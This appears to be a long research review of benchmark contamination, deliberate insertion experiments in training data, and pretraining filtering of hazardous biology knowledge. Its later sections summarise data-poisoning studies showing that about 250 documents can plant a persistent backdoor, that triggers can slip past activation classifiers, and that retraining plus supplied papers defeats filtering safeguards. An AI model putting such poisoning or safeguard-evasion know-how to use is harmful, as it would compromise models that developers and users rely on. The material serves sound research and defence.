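Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026). The figures here come from the November 2026 revision of the paper, which was first released in February.

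A string search can't find semantic duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. They embedded 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining and mid-training text and all of its post-training data, which includes about 2 million example conversations. For each test problem, they selected highly similar training examples and had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each one was a duplicate. A training problem also counted as a duplicate if it was harder than the test problem and solving it would solve the test problem too.

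One search found semantic duplicates for 76 percent of 468 test problems drawn from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, and for all 257 tasks in MBPP. Xu and colleagues had earlier found exact copies of at most 1.8 percent of MBPP tasks in any corpus they searched.

Both results depend on how often the judge is wrong. The team labelled about 20 pairs of each kind by hand and ran the judge on each pair ten times. It missed 30 percent of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, and 16.5 percent of such MBPP pairs. It also wrongly accepted 4.3 percent of CodeForces pairs in which the training problem covered only part of the test problem, and 4.5 percent of MBPP pairs that were unrelated. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their figures are more likely to be too low than too high, especially because they searched only 1 percent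 of the pretraining text.

False matches matter more than these rates suggest, because the judge compared each problem with many training examples. If it wrongly accepts 4.5 percent of unrelated pairs, an MBPP task compared with 100 unrelated examples has a 99 percent chance of at least one false match. The MBPP finding still holds, because the single most similar training example was a duplicate for 90 percent of tasks. The CodeForces finding is less certain, because the closest match was a duplicate for only 28 percent of problems, and the share rose to 77.5 percent when the team looked at the closest 100. The judge accepted none of the 46 CodeForces pairs that were unrelated or merely related, but 46 pairs are too few to rule out a false-match rate of 1 percent, which would affect 63 percent of problems at 100 comparisons each. A second prompt rechecked selected matches, which should have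 removed some of the false ones.

Of the problem pairs counted as duplicates, 63 percent in CodeForces and 43 percent in MBPP had different statements and shared only the algorithm that solves them. Rewordings in the same language made up 10 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 19 percent of the MBPP pairs.

One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first task into the second, but noticing this is part of the test. If the second task counts as contamination, so would a textbook chapter on the method that solves it. Other MBPP tasks are so basic that any corpus containing code would include them, such as "find the volume of a sphere", whose duplicate is a single line of C.

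The CodeForces and MBPP results are strong evidence that most problems in these tests resemble something in the training data, but weaker evidence that Olmo 3 has an unfair advantage on the tests.

### Why decontamination misses reworded questions

Decontamination is the removal of test questions from training data. Ai2 claimed "much stronger decontamination" for Olmo 3's corpus in an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. But when Spiesberger and colleagues applied published decontamination methods to the semantic duplicates they had found, none removed more than 6.5 percent.

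Nearly all of the methods used to search training text for test questions compare strings. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine model releases, including GPT-4, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the checks look for runs of 10 to 20 tokens that also occur in a test question, so they can easily miss a paraphrase. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a check based on meaning, and it doesn't describe how the check works.

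Looser matching wouldn't solve the problem. Spiesberger and colleagues found that only 60 to 85 percent of pairs with a similarity score above 0.8 were duplicates, and that many duplicates scored much lower. A high threshold would therefore leave many duplicates in place, and lowering it to catch them would delete a lot of harmless text.

They suggest training a small model to recognize duplicates instead, and built two as a first attempt. The one for MBPP found 89 percent of the duplicates in a validation set and the one for CodeForces found 84 percent, with few false alarms. Both were trained on Gemini's judgements and scored against them, so they share its mistakes. Each works for only one test. A developer who wanted to protect fifty tests would need a model that works for all of them, and would still have to decide whether a shared algorithm counts as a duplicate.

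### The ZebraLogic puzzles

Decontamination can also fail on exact copies. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house, what they drink and so on. While searching for reworded puzzles, Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies, with solutions, in the reinforcement-learning data of Olmo 3 Instruct, the version of the model that answers users directly. The data contained at least 49.5 percent of all the puzzles and at least 70 percent of those with a grid of four by four or larger.

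Any of the usual string searches would have found these copies, so the most likely explanation is that nobody ran one on this dataset for this test.

Ai2 had published ZebraLogic scores for the model after each stage of post-training. The model solved 18 percent of the puzzles after training on example answers, 28.4 percent after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 32.9 percent after reinforcement learning. The team found no copies of the puzzles in the answer pairs, so they attribute the first increase to better general reasoning. They think the second increase, of 4.5 percentage points, was probably due to training on the test.

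Some of those 4.5 points could be real improvement, since reinforcement learning on other puzzles and mathematics problems also teaches reasoning. Comparing the gain on copied puzzles with the gain on the rest would help separate improvement from memorization, though the copied puzzles tend to be larger and harder. The copies had a limited effect in any case. If 49.5 percent of the puzzles were in the training data and the model solved only 32.9 percent of the whole test, it failed at least a third of the puzzles it could have trained on. Memorization may have been weak because reinforcement learning doesn't show a model the answer to copy.

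Outsiders could find the error only because Ai2 publishes its reinforcement-learning data. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is more contaminated than other models, because this would punish a developer for being open.

### What happens when a model trains on duplicates

To find out whether semantic duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three tests in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of the problems in one half, then tested it on both halves. They also gave the model a second test on a similar subject as a control. If training on duplicates from one half improves the score on the other half but not on the control, the model has learned something about the test rather than a general skill. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization.

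The table shows percent accuracy on the half of the problems that the team held out of training. Ranges span the results from different ways of making the duplicates.

| Test | No fine-tuning | After exact copies | After semantic duplicates | Control test, before and after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.3 | 86.0 to 87.9 | True Detective: 28.3, then 28.3 to 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 43.4 | 28.4 to 36.8 | ARC-Challenge: 50.1, then 49.3 to 50.7 |
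| MBPP | 46.4 | 48.8 | 53.6 | HumanEval: 55.3, then 67.0 |

Only MuSR, a set of computer-generated murder mysteries, clearly fits the pattern. Held-out accuracy rose by 20 to 22 percentage points and the control stayed flat. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates didn't help, and the most heavily altered ones made the model worse. That experiment was also compromised because half of the puzzles were already in the model's training data. On MBPP, the held-out gain of 7.2 points is within about one and a half standard errors of zero, and the control, HumanEval, improved by more than the test. HumanEval also consists of short Python tasks, so the model seems to have improved at programming in general.

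The controls whose scores stayed flat are also weak evidence, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on True Detective, so the test may be too hard for the model to show improvement. ARC-Challenge covers school science, and there is little reason to expect practice on logic puzzles to help with that.

The team also fine-tuned the model on training examples that were not duplicates of the test problems but had similar embeddings. Accuracy hardly changed on MuSR and MBPP, and fell from 36.9 to 22.9 percent on ZebraLogic. This rules out the idea that any text on a similar topic would have had the same effect.

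Olmo 3's higher MuSR score after training on duplicates of the test mysteries could come from practice at solving this kind of mystery. One program generated all the mysteries, each with two suspects and clues about means, motive and opportunity, so a duplicate of one is also a worked example of how to solve the rest. The quality of the worked solutions also made a difference. Olmo 3 scored about 86 percent after training on solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6 percent itself, and about 82 percent after training on solutions by GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84 percent. Olmo 3 may mainly have been learning the method used in the solutions. A better control would be to train on new mysteries from the same program that duplicate nothing in the test. If those raised the score just as much, duplication would not be the cause.

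These experiments used far more duplicates than a normal training set contains, so the team ran a second set with a more realistic amount. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP task. They used the same rate for each of 125 MuSR mysteries, which have no natural duplicates in Olmo 3's data, by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary post-training examples with duplicates. They trained the base versions of Olmo 3 7B and two Chinese models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, on this mix.

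After ten passes through the data, the models trained with semantic duplicates scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the held-out mysteries than models trained without them. For the two Qwen models, exact copies had about the same effect. The result for Olmo 3 is less certain, because there was no difference after five passes and part of the later gap arose because the score of the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent.

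Calling this duplication rate "realistic" is generous, because it comes from MBPP, whose tasks are among the most common in programming. CodeForces problems had only a few duplicates each. Over ten passes, the model also trained on duplicates of each mystery 40 times. The experiments show that a modest share of duplicates can raise scores on problems that have none, but they don't measure how much of any published score is due to this.

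If the effect is real, it undermines the method that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Scoring a model again on only the clean questions reveals contamination if the model does better on the questions it has memorized. But if duplicates of some questions also raise the score on the others, the two scores will look the same. In the first set of experiments, accuracy on the two halves of a test usually differed by no more than 3 points after training on duplicates. Getting the same score without the contaminated questions is therefore only weak evidence that contamination made no difference.

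A developer might want this kind of learning, because if the training data covers most of the tasks that people bring to a model, users get good answers whether or not the model could handle something entirely new. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a reasonable goal, but a high score then shows that the training data covers the test, and may not predict how the model will do on unfamiliar problems. They recommend that developers report a control test from the same field with each score, and choose one on which the model does well above chance.

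### Tests of safety

Published searches of open corpora appear to have looked only for questions from capability tests, not from tests of hazardous knowledge or honesty. This may be because research on whether tests are valid and research on safety have typically developed in parallel, as Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) observe in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. If a model had memorized test answers from its training text, it would look more dangerous than it is on a hazardous-knowledge test and more trustworthy than it is on an honesty test.

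## Training runs with documents added on purpose

A search can show that a test question or a page of a novel was in the training text, but not how it affected the model. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole et al., 2025) points out that it is hard to tell whether a model memorized a sentence because the sentence is simple or because the corpus repeats it.

Researchers can separate the effect of repetition from that of simplicity or fame by adding the text themselves. They pick the items, assign each a random number of copies, and choose the part of training in which the copies appear. Because the assignment is random, items with 64 copies and items with none are equally simple and famous on average, so a consistent difference in recall must come from the copies. Some studies also do a counterfactual run, training a second model on the same corpus without the additions to see how the model would have behaved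 anyway.

### Paired models in Hubble

Hubble is a suite of open-data models built for comparing training with and without added texts. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of DCLM-baseline. For each of the four combinations, they trained a standard model and a "perturbed" one, whose data differs only in the added texts. They first deleted 7,540 documents that matched those texts, so that each text would appear only as many times as they added it.

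| Risk | What the team added | How they tested for it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | passages from popular and unpopular old books and recent Wikipedia articles; one of two paraphrases of a sentence | the probability the model gives the passage, and which paraphrase it prefers |
| Privacy | biographies with nine personal details each; human rights court cases; chats under random usernames | whether the model can fill in a missing detail or match a user to a description |
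| Contamination | questions from five established tests, including MMLU, and two newer ones | mainly accuracy on the questions |

Most items got 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. The additions totaled 79.9 million tokens, which was 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger one. The perturbed models did no worse on general tests.

On nearly all the tasks, the 8B model memorized less from the same number of copies when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion. Text that appears 16 times in the Pile therefore doesn't carry the same risk of memorization as text that appears 16 times in Dolma 3, even for models of equal size. The 8B models also memorized text from fewer copies than the 1B models did.

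To study timing, the team trained six more 1B models with the additions confined to one half or one quarter of training. The finished model had not memorized the copies when they all came in the first quarter, but it memorized more when they came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Wei and colleagues recommend that developers put sensitive text early in training. This would protect the text less if the developer publishes checkpoints, as most developers of open-data models do, because an early checkpoint may still have the text memorized.

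The choice of test also affects the result. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised the probability that an 8B model assigned to it, but a test of verbatim recall found no effect until 16 copies. For the biographies, an attacker who already knew most of a person's details could infer the missing one almost every time after 16 copies, while one who knew only the name did much worse. When paraphrases replaced the exact copies, name-only attacks on the 8B model became more successful at high counts. This fits the earlier evidence that varied wording helps a model recall a fact, so removing exact duplicates may do little to protect the privacy of someone whom many pages describe in different words.

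In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on three of the tests. But training on some of a test's questions mostly didn't help with the rest, and on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, it lowered accuracy on them. Training on a paraphrase of an MMLU question didn't help with the original either. Spiesberger and colleagues found the opposite for murder mysteries, but they fine-tuned a capable model on worked solutions, which is far more concentrated training than a few questions scattered through pretraining.

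The pairs also provide a target for unlearning, the attempt to remove a text's influence without retraining. A successful method would make the perturbed model behave like the standard one on the removed texts without changing its behavior elsewhere. Wei and colleagues tried three methods, all of which also damaged the model's recall of similar texts it was supposed to keep.

### Forgetting between copies

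In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training from OLMo checkpoints and added passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They added each passage ten times, once every 100 steps. The probability that the model assigned to the correct fact jumped after each copy, then declined as training continued on other text.

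Exact copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps both were at a similar level. The 7B model gained more from each copy than the 1B model. Later checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones, so having trained on more text didn't help the model learn a fact faster.

This suggests why Kandpal and colleagues found a link between how often a fact appears in the training data and how well the model recalls it. If a fact comes up too rarely, the model forgets what it learned from one mention before it reaches the next. Chang and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation, but their experiments cover only a few thousand steps of a much longer training run.

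Adding documents can also isolate the effect of the training objective. Hernández-Cano and colleagues added book passages to Apertus's data to test the Goldfish objective, but the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, so dilution of the passages could have contributed to its low recall. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) trained comparable models with and without Goldfish. After 128 exposures, the standard 8B model's continuations of most passages scored above 0.95 on a measure of overlap with the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The Goldfish models' scores stayed below 0.4.

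### How many copies of a test raise its score

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* trained small models on web text with added questions from seven multiple-choice tests. Each model got about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, the ratio popularized by the Chinchilla model. The table shows percent accuracy on questions left out of the training text and on questions added 4, 12 or 144 times.

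| Parameters | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350M | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774M | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6B | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

These are large effects, but few developers now stop training so early. OLMo 7B, for example, trained on 17.5 times the Chinchilla amount. When the study trained the 124M model on 15 times the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies no longer made a detectable difference. The study also added four copies of test questions to the training data of a partly trained OLMo 7B, which raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. Continuing on clean text for 13 percent of the remaining training time removed 87 percent of that gain, leaving about 2 points.

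A multiple-choice question requires only a small shift in probability towards the right option, but on MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, the model has to write out a solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on corpora containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole MATH test. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models, but at about 100 copies they jumped close to the maximum.

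That jump doesn't establish a general threshold. The MATH test is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies made up about 2 percent of the largest model's training data and about a fifth of the smallest model's. In a corpus of 6 trillion tokens, 2 percent would be 120 billion tokens of MATH problems. Still, some developers' models seem to have been trained on a lot of test data, since *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found public base models that write out further test questions, with answers, after finishing the one in the prompt.

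The high scores came from memorization. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models solved almost none of them. The uncontaminated models solved almost none either, so the experiment can't show how contamination would interact with real mathematical ability.

A single copy of the test did lower a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. Almost all the models trained with one copy had a lower loss on the test than Schaeffer and colleagues estimate an uncontaminated model could reach with unlimited computing power. They extrapolated this estimate from five small models, so the evidence that one copy lowers the loss is stronger than the evidence that it lowers the loss more than unlimited computing power would.

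Later training changed the inflation in two ways:

- **More fresh text** raised the loss on MATH for heavily contaminated models and lowered it for clean ones. For the 34M models, the effect reversed at about 32 copies of the test, and for the 93M models at one copy.
- **Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems** lowered the loss on the test for models with fewer than ten copies and raised it for those with more. The contaminated models were learning to solve problems while forgetting the solutions they had memorized, and the forgetting had the larger effect.

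A drop in test performance after fine-tuning could mean that the earlier score was inflated, although developers would normally regard the drop as damage.

Sampling settings matter because one wrong token can derail a memorized solution. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 99 percent, it will reproduce a 500-token solution less than 1 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). In practice, the probabilities improve as the solution goes on. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss on token number t usually follows

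loss(t) ≈ E + A·t^(−α)

where E, A and α depend on the model and the number of copies. The chance of reproducing the whole solution is e raised to minus the sum of these losses. If E is above zero, the chance shrinks exponentially with length. If E is about zero and α is at most 1, it shrinks more slowly but still approaches zero. If α is above 1, the sum levels off, and the model has a fixed chance of reciting even a very long solution.

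Raising the sampling temperature has roughly the same effect as lowering α. Raising it from 0 to 1 halved the scores of models with ten copies or fewer and cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. An evaluator could use this to check a suspicious score, but would need a comparison model, because scores achieved without contamination also fall.

### Planted text in Gaperon

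Hubble's largest corpus is 500 billion tokens, much less than developers now use. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens that included planted text. The planted text included two harmless triggers, short phrases that make the model switch from English to French or German. Each trigger appeared in 25,600 texts, and the models trained on each text once.

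The triggers worked in 90 to 91 percent of trials for the smallest model, over 98 percent for the 8B model and at least 99 percent for the largest. The team also planted 130 entries of fictional knowledge from Chang and colleagues, but left the analysis for later. All the Gaperon models were trained on the planted text, so there is no matching model without it for comparison. This hardly matters for the triggers, because no ordinary model would switch to German in response to an arbitrary phrase. A comparison model would matter more for studying subtle effects on general behaviour.

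Other researchers have used the triggers to study how a planted behaviour works inside a model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compared the real triggers with similar fake ones to isolate what the model does only for the real ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that language classifiers applied to a model's internal activity missed a French trigger's signal in the middle layers, so a defence that looked for signs of French there would fail. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which mainly used the two smaller Gaperon models, warns that triggers for harmful instructions or tool use may work differently.

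Godey and colleagues also deliberately contaminated some versions of the models by adding test questions late in training. The 8B version's MMLU score rose from 52.0 to 64.9 percent, but its average score matched Qwen2 7B's only once test questions made up 16 percent of the late training mix. Contamination also raised the score on CareQA, a healthcare test the team had kept out of training, by up to 17 points. Unlike the small models trained on MATH, these models got better at some questions they had never trained on, perhaps because the added tests included medical questions in a similar format.

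The searches of web text showed that a carefully selected corpus can contain more test questions than a raw crawl. One possible reason is that developers commonly score web pages with a quality classifier and keep the highest-scoring ones. Godey and colleagues hid 35 test questions, with their answers, among 99,965 web documents and ranked them all with four such classifiers. The classifier used for DCLM-baseline put every hidden question from MMLU and GSM8K in the top 5 percent. Keeping only that 5 percent would make those questions about 20 times more common in the corpus.

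The classifier had learned to give higher scores to text resembling instructions with answers and simple explanations from a Reddit forum, and exam questions resemble both. Gaperon's own classifier, trained to judge general writing quality, didn't noticeably favour the test questions. The sample is small, but the effect is large and has an obvious cause. This effect could help explain why the team found 24 percent of MMLU questions in OLMo 2's training data but 1 percent in the first OLMo's, since the two corpora used different classifiers.

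### How few documents can change a model

Gaperon's triggers are a harmless form of data poisoning. A behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger is called a backdoor. Web pages are an obvious way for an attacker to poison training data, because anyone can publish them and developers can't read everything they collect.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of Dolma, with poisoned documents making up 0.1 percent of the data. They then gave the models ordinary post-training to see whether it would remove the effects. Three of the four attacks persisted. One made the model produce gibberish, another made it reveal its prompt, and a third made it favour certain products or false claims. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist. The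 gibberish attack still worked when poisoned documents made up only 0.001 percent of the data, or about a million tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that poisoning does not become harder as corpora grow, because an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed percentage. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on up to 260 billion tokens. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

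This seems to contradict Hubble, where a larger corpus diluted the effect of the same number of copies. One possible reason is that all 250 documents teach the same simple response to a phrase that ordinary text doesn't use, so training on other text is unlikely to overwrite it. A memorized passage consists of common words, which the model keeps learning to continue in other ways. Larger models also learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text. Still, Souly and colleagues found that a different backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text alone.

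Given these results, someone browsing a public corpus is very unlikely to find poisoned documents. OLMo 2 32B's training data contains 3.2 billion documents. If 250 of them were poisoned, or about one in 13 million, a person who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of seeing one. An index doesn't help much while the trigger phrase is unknown, because searching for unusual phrases that occur a few hundred times would turn up vast numbers of harmless ones.

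Testing a model might not reveal that its training data was poisoned. Zhang and colleagues poisoned models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger, and without the trigger those models wrote as fluently as clean ones. Once someone notices strange behaviour, open data lets them search for the phrase that caused it, find the documents and retrain without them. Only the developer can do this when the data is closed.

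Both studies put the documents straight into the training data. A crawler would first have to collect a real attacker's pages, which would then have to survive filtering and deduplication, so 250 published pages might not become 250 training documents. The pretraining attack that Souly and colleagues tested at every model size only makes the model produce gibberish, which is probably much easier to teach than a complicated harmful behaviour.

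### Small models, artificial text and few runs

Insertion experiments give much clearer evidence of cause than counts do, but their numerical results are hard to apply to other models. Commercial models have more parameters than the models in these studies, which lets them memorize from fewer copies, but they also have more training data, which dilutes each copy. No one can calculate from Hubble's results how many copies of a novel a trillion-parameter model would need to memorize it. The directions of the effects are more reliable because several teams found them with different models and texts.

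The added texts are also unlike most of what a model learns from. An invented person appears in no other document, so the model doesn't see the kind of news stories, forum posts and lists that reinforce each other when they mention a real person. Hubble partly tests whether this matters by comparing passages from popular and unpopular books. Wei and colleagues expected models to memorize passages from popular books more easily because other pages discuss those books, but the 1B models showed no noticeable difference and the 8B models only a slight one.

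The compute required limits the number of runs. Hubble used about 200,000 GPU hours, and Schaeffer and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and dose. Relying on a single run is less of a problem when it contains thousands of randomly assigned texts, as Hubble's do, because researchers can compare the texts with each other. But all of those comparisons still depend on the same model and training order. Souly and colleagues repeated each of their main configurations three times, which makes their finding more reliable.

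*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) reduced the cost by putting ten experiments into one training run. The run retrained the 1B version of OLMo 2 on 210 billion tokens, of which 1.8 percent were changed for the experiments. It reproduced the main results of five earlier studies, including one on contamination. In the contamination experiment, four copies of a test question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. On other test questions, the model scored 55.2 percent, compared with 55.5 percent for the ordinary OLMo 2 at the same stage of training.

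In one of the repeated experiments, the model completed 74.4 percent of a set of passages word for word, although none of them had appeared word for word in its training data. An exact-match count of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can't recite a passage.

Experiments can share a training run only if they don't affect each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked this by taking a partly trained model, training it briefly on the data for one experiment, and measuring the outcomes of the others. They found no significant interference, though the method was unsuitable for the experiment on word-for-word completion. The same check did detect interference between ordinary benchmarks, as training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. Wei and colleagues checked Hubble more directly by training separate 1B models, each with only the copyright, privacy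 or contamination texts added, and got matching results.

Bordt and Pawelczyk expect shared runs to suit experiments that change a small part of the data and have a large, specific effect. Changing a large share of the corpus could alter the model's general behaviour and distort every other experiment in the run, so a study that removes a whole subject from the training text may still need a run of its own.

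## Training runs that change hazardous or AI-related text

Safety researchers have retrained models without text on hazardous subjects to find out where hazardous knowledge comes from and whether a developer can keep a model from learning it. Kandpal and colleagues similarly retrained models without documents about particular facts. Some safety researchers have also changed the amount of text about AI systems to see whether descriptions of misbehaving AI make a model behave worse.

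### How much harmful text web corpora contain

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label 3 million English web pages, one million each from Common Crawl and two corpora derived from it, C4 and FineWeb. They separated toxic pages, which promote or enable harm, from topical pages, which only discuss it (for example, a history of riots or an article on suicide prevention). The table gives the percentage of pages in each group. A page can fall into several categories.

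| Kind of page | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Toxic: self-harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Toxic: misinformation and bias | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Toxic, total | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Topical, total | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

FineWeb is filtered, but its share of toxic text is almost as high as the raw crawl's. It has much less sexual content than the crawl and more pages that encourage self-harm, a category that includes extreme dieting. Such pages can read like ordinary health advice, so a list of banned words would miss many of them.

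The totals are approximate. On 491 pages that two experts had labelled, GPT-4o found 79 percent of the toxic pages, and 87 percent of the pages it flagged were toxic. About a third of those test pages were toxic, compared with a few percent of the web, so false alarms probably make up more than 13 percent of the pages flagged in the audit.

In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) object that audits like this one use only samples. A sample of a million pages is easily enough to estimate a share of 2 percent, but it could miss a rare kind of page altogether. The team instead built a searchable index of 1.5 TB of web text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German.

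Searching by phrase doesn't separate text that promotes a claim from text that reports on or rejects it. In a trial search of an English corpus for "vaccines cause autism", one of the top five exact matches promoted the claim, and the others reported on lawsuits about it or rejected it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes that developers publish a report card for each corpus, with counts of harmful phrases from infini-gram. Those counts would also include text that rebuts harmful claims along with text that promotes them.

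These audits provide little information about hazardous knowledge. Most of the toxic pages on illegal activities were about smuggling or hacking, and none of the five categories covers the science behind weapons. A technical paper on viruses would probably count as safe or topical.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered its corpus

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats and trained new models on the rest. They wanted a safeguard for models with public weights, which anyone can retrain. Developers usually add safeguards in post-training, and a few hundred steps of further training can often undo them.

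The models have 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as Pythia. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM web text and then on a mid-training mix of 50 billion tokens. Half of that mix is web text, and the rest is mainly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions.

The filter has two stages:

1. **A blocklist.** Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on relevant biology, which left 6,178 terms after refinement. Any document with at least two of the terms was flagged.
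2. **A classifier.** A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, scored each flagged document. Those below a threshold went back into the corpus.

The blocklist flagged 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, about 35 million, and 9.36 percent of the mid-training documents. On labelled test documents, it caught 98 percent of the relevant ones, but fewer than half of those it flagged were relevant. Adding the classifier reduced the share removed from mid-training to 4.96 percent. Using both the blocklist and the classifier throughout would add less than 1 percent to the compute used for training.

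The 4.96 percent figure is a poor estimate of how much hazardous text the corpus contains. O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier's threshold at about 0.01, so the filter removed documents that the classifier gave even a 1 or 2 percent chance of being relevant. These included a news item on oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed 0.94 percent of pretraining documents and 2.02 percent of mid-training documents, which is probably closer to the true share.

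Most of the documents removed from the mid-training mix were scientific papers or web pages. This suggests that the knowledge comes largely from published research, but the filter was built mainly from papers, so it would detect papers best.

### Questions that a model can answer without the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a safer proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25 percent, but always picking the longest option scores 46 percent.

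People who write exam questions often make the right answer longer, because it needs qualifications to be strictly true. Wrong options may also be implausible to anyone who knows some general biology. Three capable models scored between 50 and 55 percent when given only the options.

A model could therefore do well on the test after filtering had removed the knowledge it is meant to measure. O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions:

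- **A reduced multiple-choice test** leaves out the 405 questions that all three models got right from the options alone. The other 868 remain.
- **A completion test** of 1,076 questions doesn't show the model the options. It measures how probable the model finds each answer by itself, adjusted for length, so the model can't compare the options.

The table gives percent accuracy. The general score averages four tests of academic knowledge, everyday reasoning and reading.

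| Filter | Reduced multiple choice | Completion | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist only, throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist in pretraining, both stages in mid-training | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did no better than chance on the completion test but still scored 9 or 10 points above chance on the reduced multiple-choice test. Some of that margin could come from knowledge the filter missed, and some from shortcuts, since the reduced test still includes questions that only two of the three models guessed correctly.

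The filtered models might also have done worse because filtering removed practice with exam questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 practice documents in the multiple-choice format. Both improved by about 2 points, so the gap between them did not change.

Filtering probably did not cause the higher general score in the last row. Nearly all of the increase comes from one reading test, LAMBADA, and the practice questions alone also raised scores on that test by 8 to 10 points.

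The experiment is strong evidence that the knowledge came from the removed documents, but it can't identify which ones mattered, because the blocklist also removed a lot of ordinary medical text. The filter was built from a collection that includes the papers behind the test questions, so it may work better on this test than on hazardous biology in general.

### Retraining a filtered model and giving it the information

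O'Brien and colleagues tested how easily someone could restore the knowledge by training the models on the biology papers used to build the filter, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text.

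An attack of ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two processors, which is not much for a determined attacker, and running it longer would cost little more. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find good training text harder to get than computing power. Building the WMDP tests and datasets, which cover biology and other fields, cost more than $200,000.

Filtering gives no protection when the information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore use a hazardous paper it finds online, though a person with the same tool could find the paper too.

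Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering protected better than either alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

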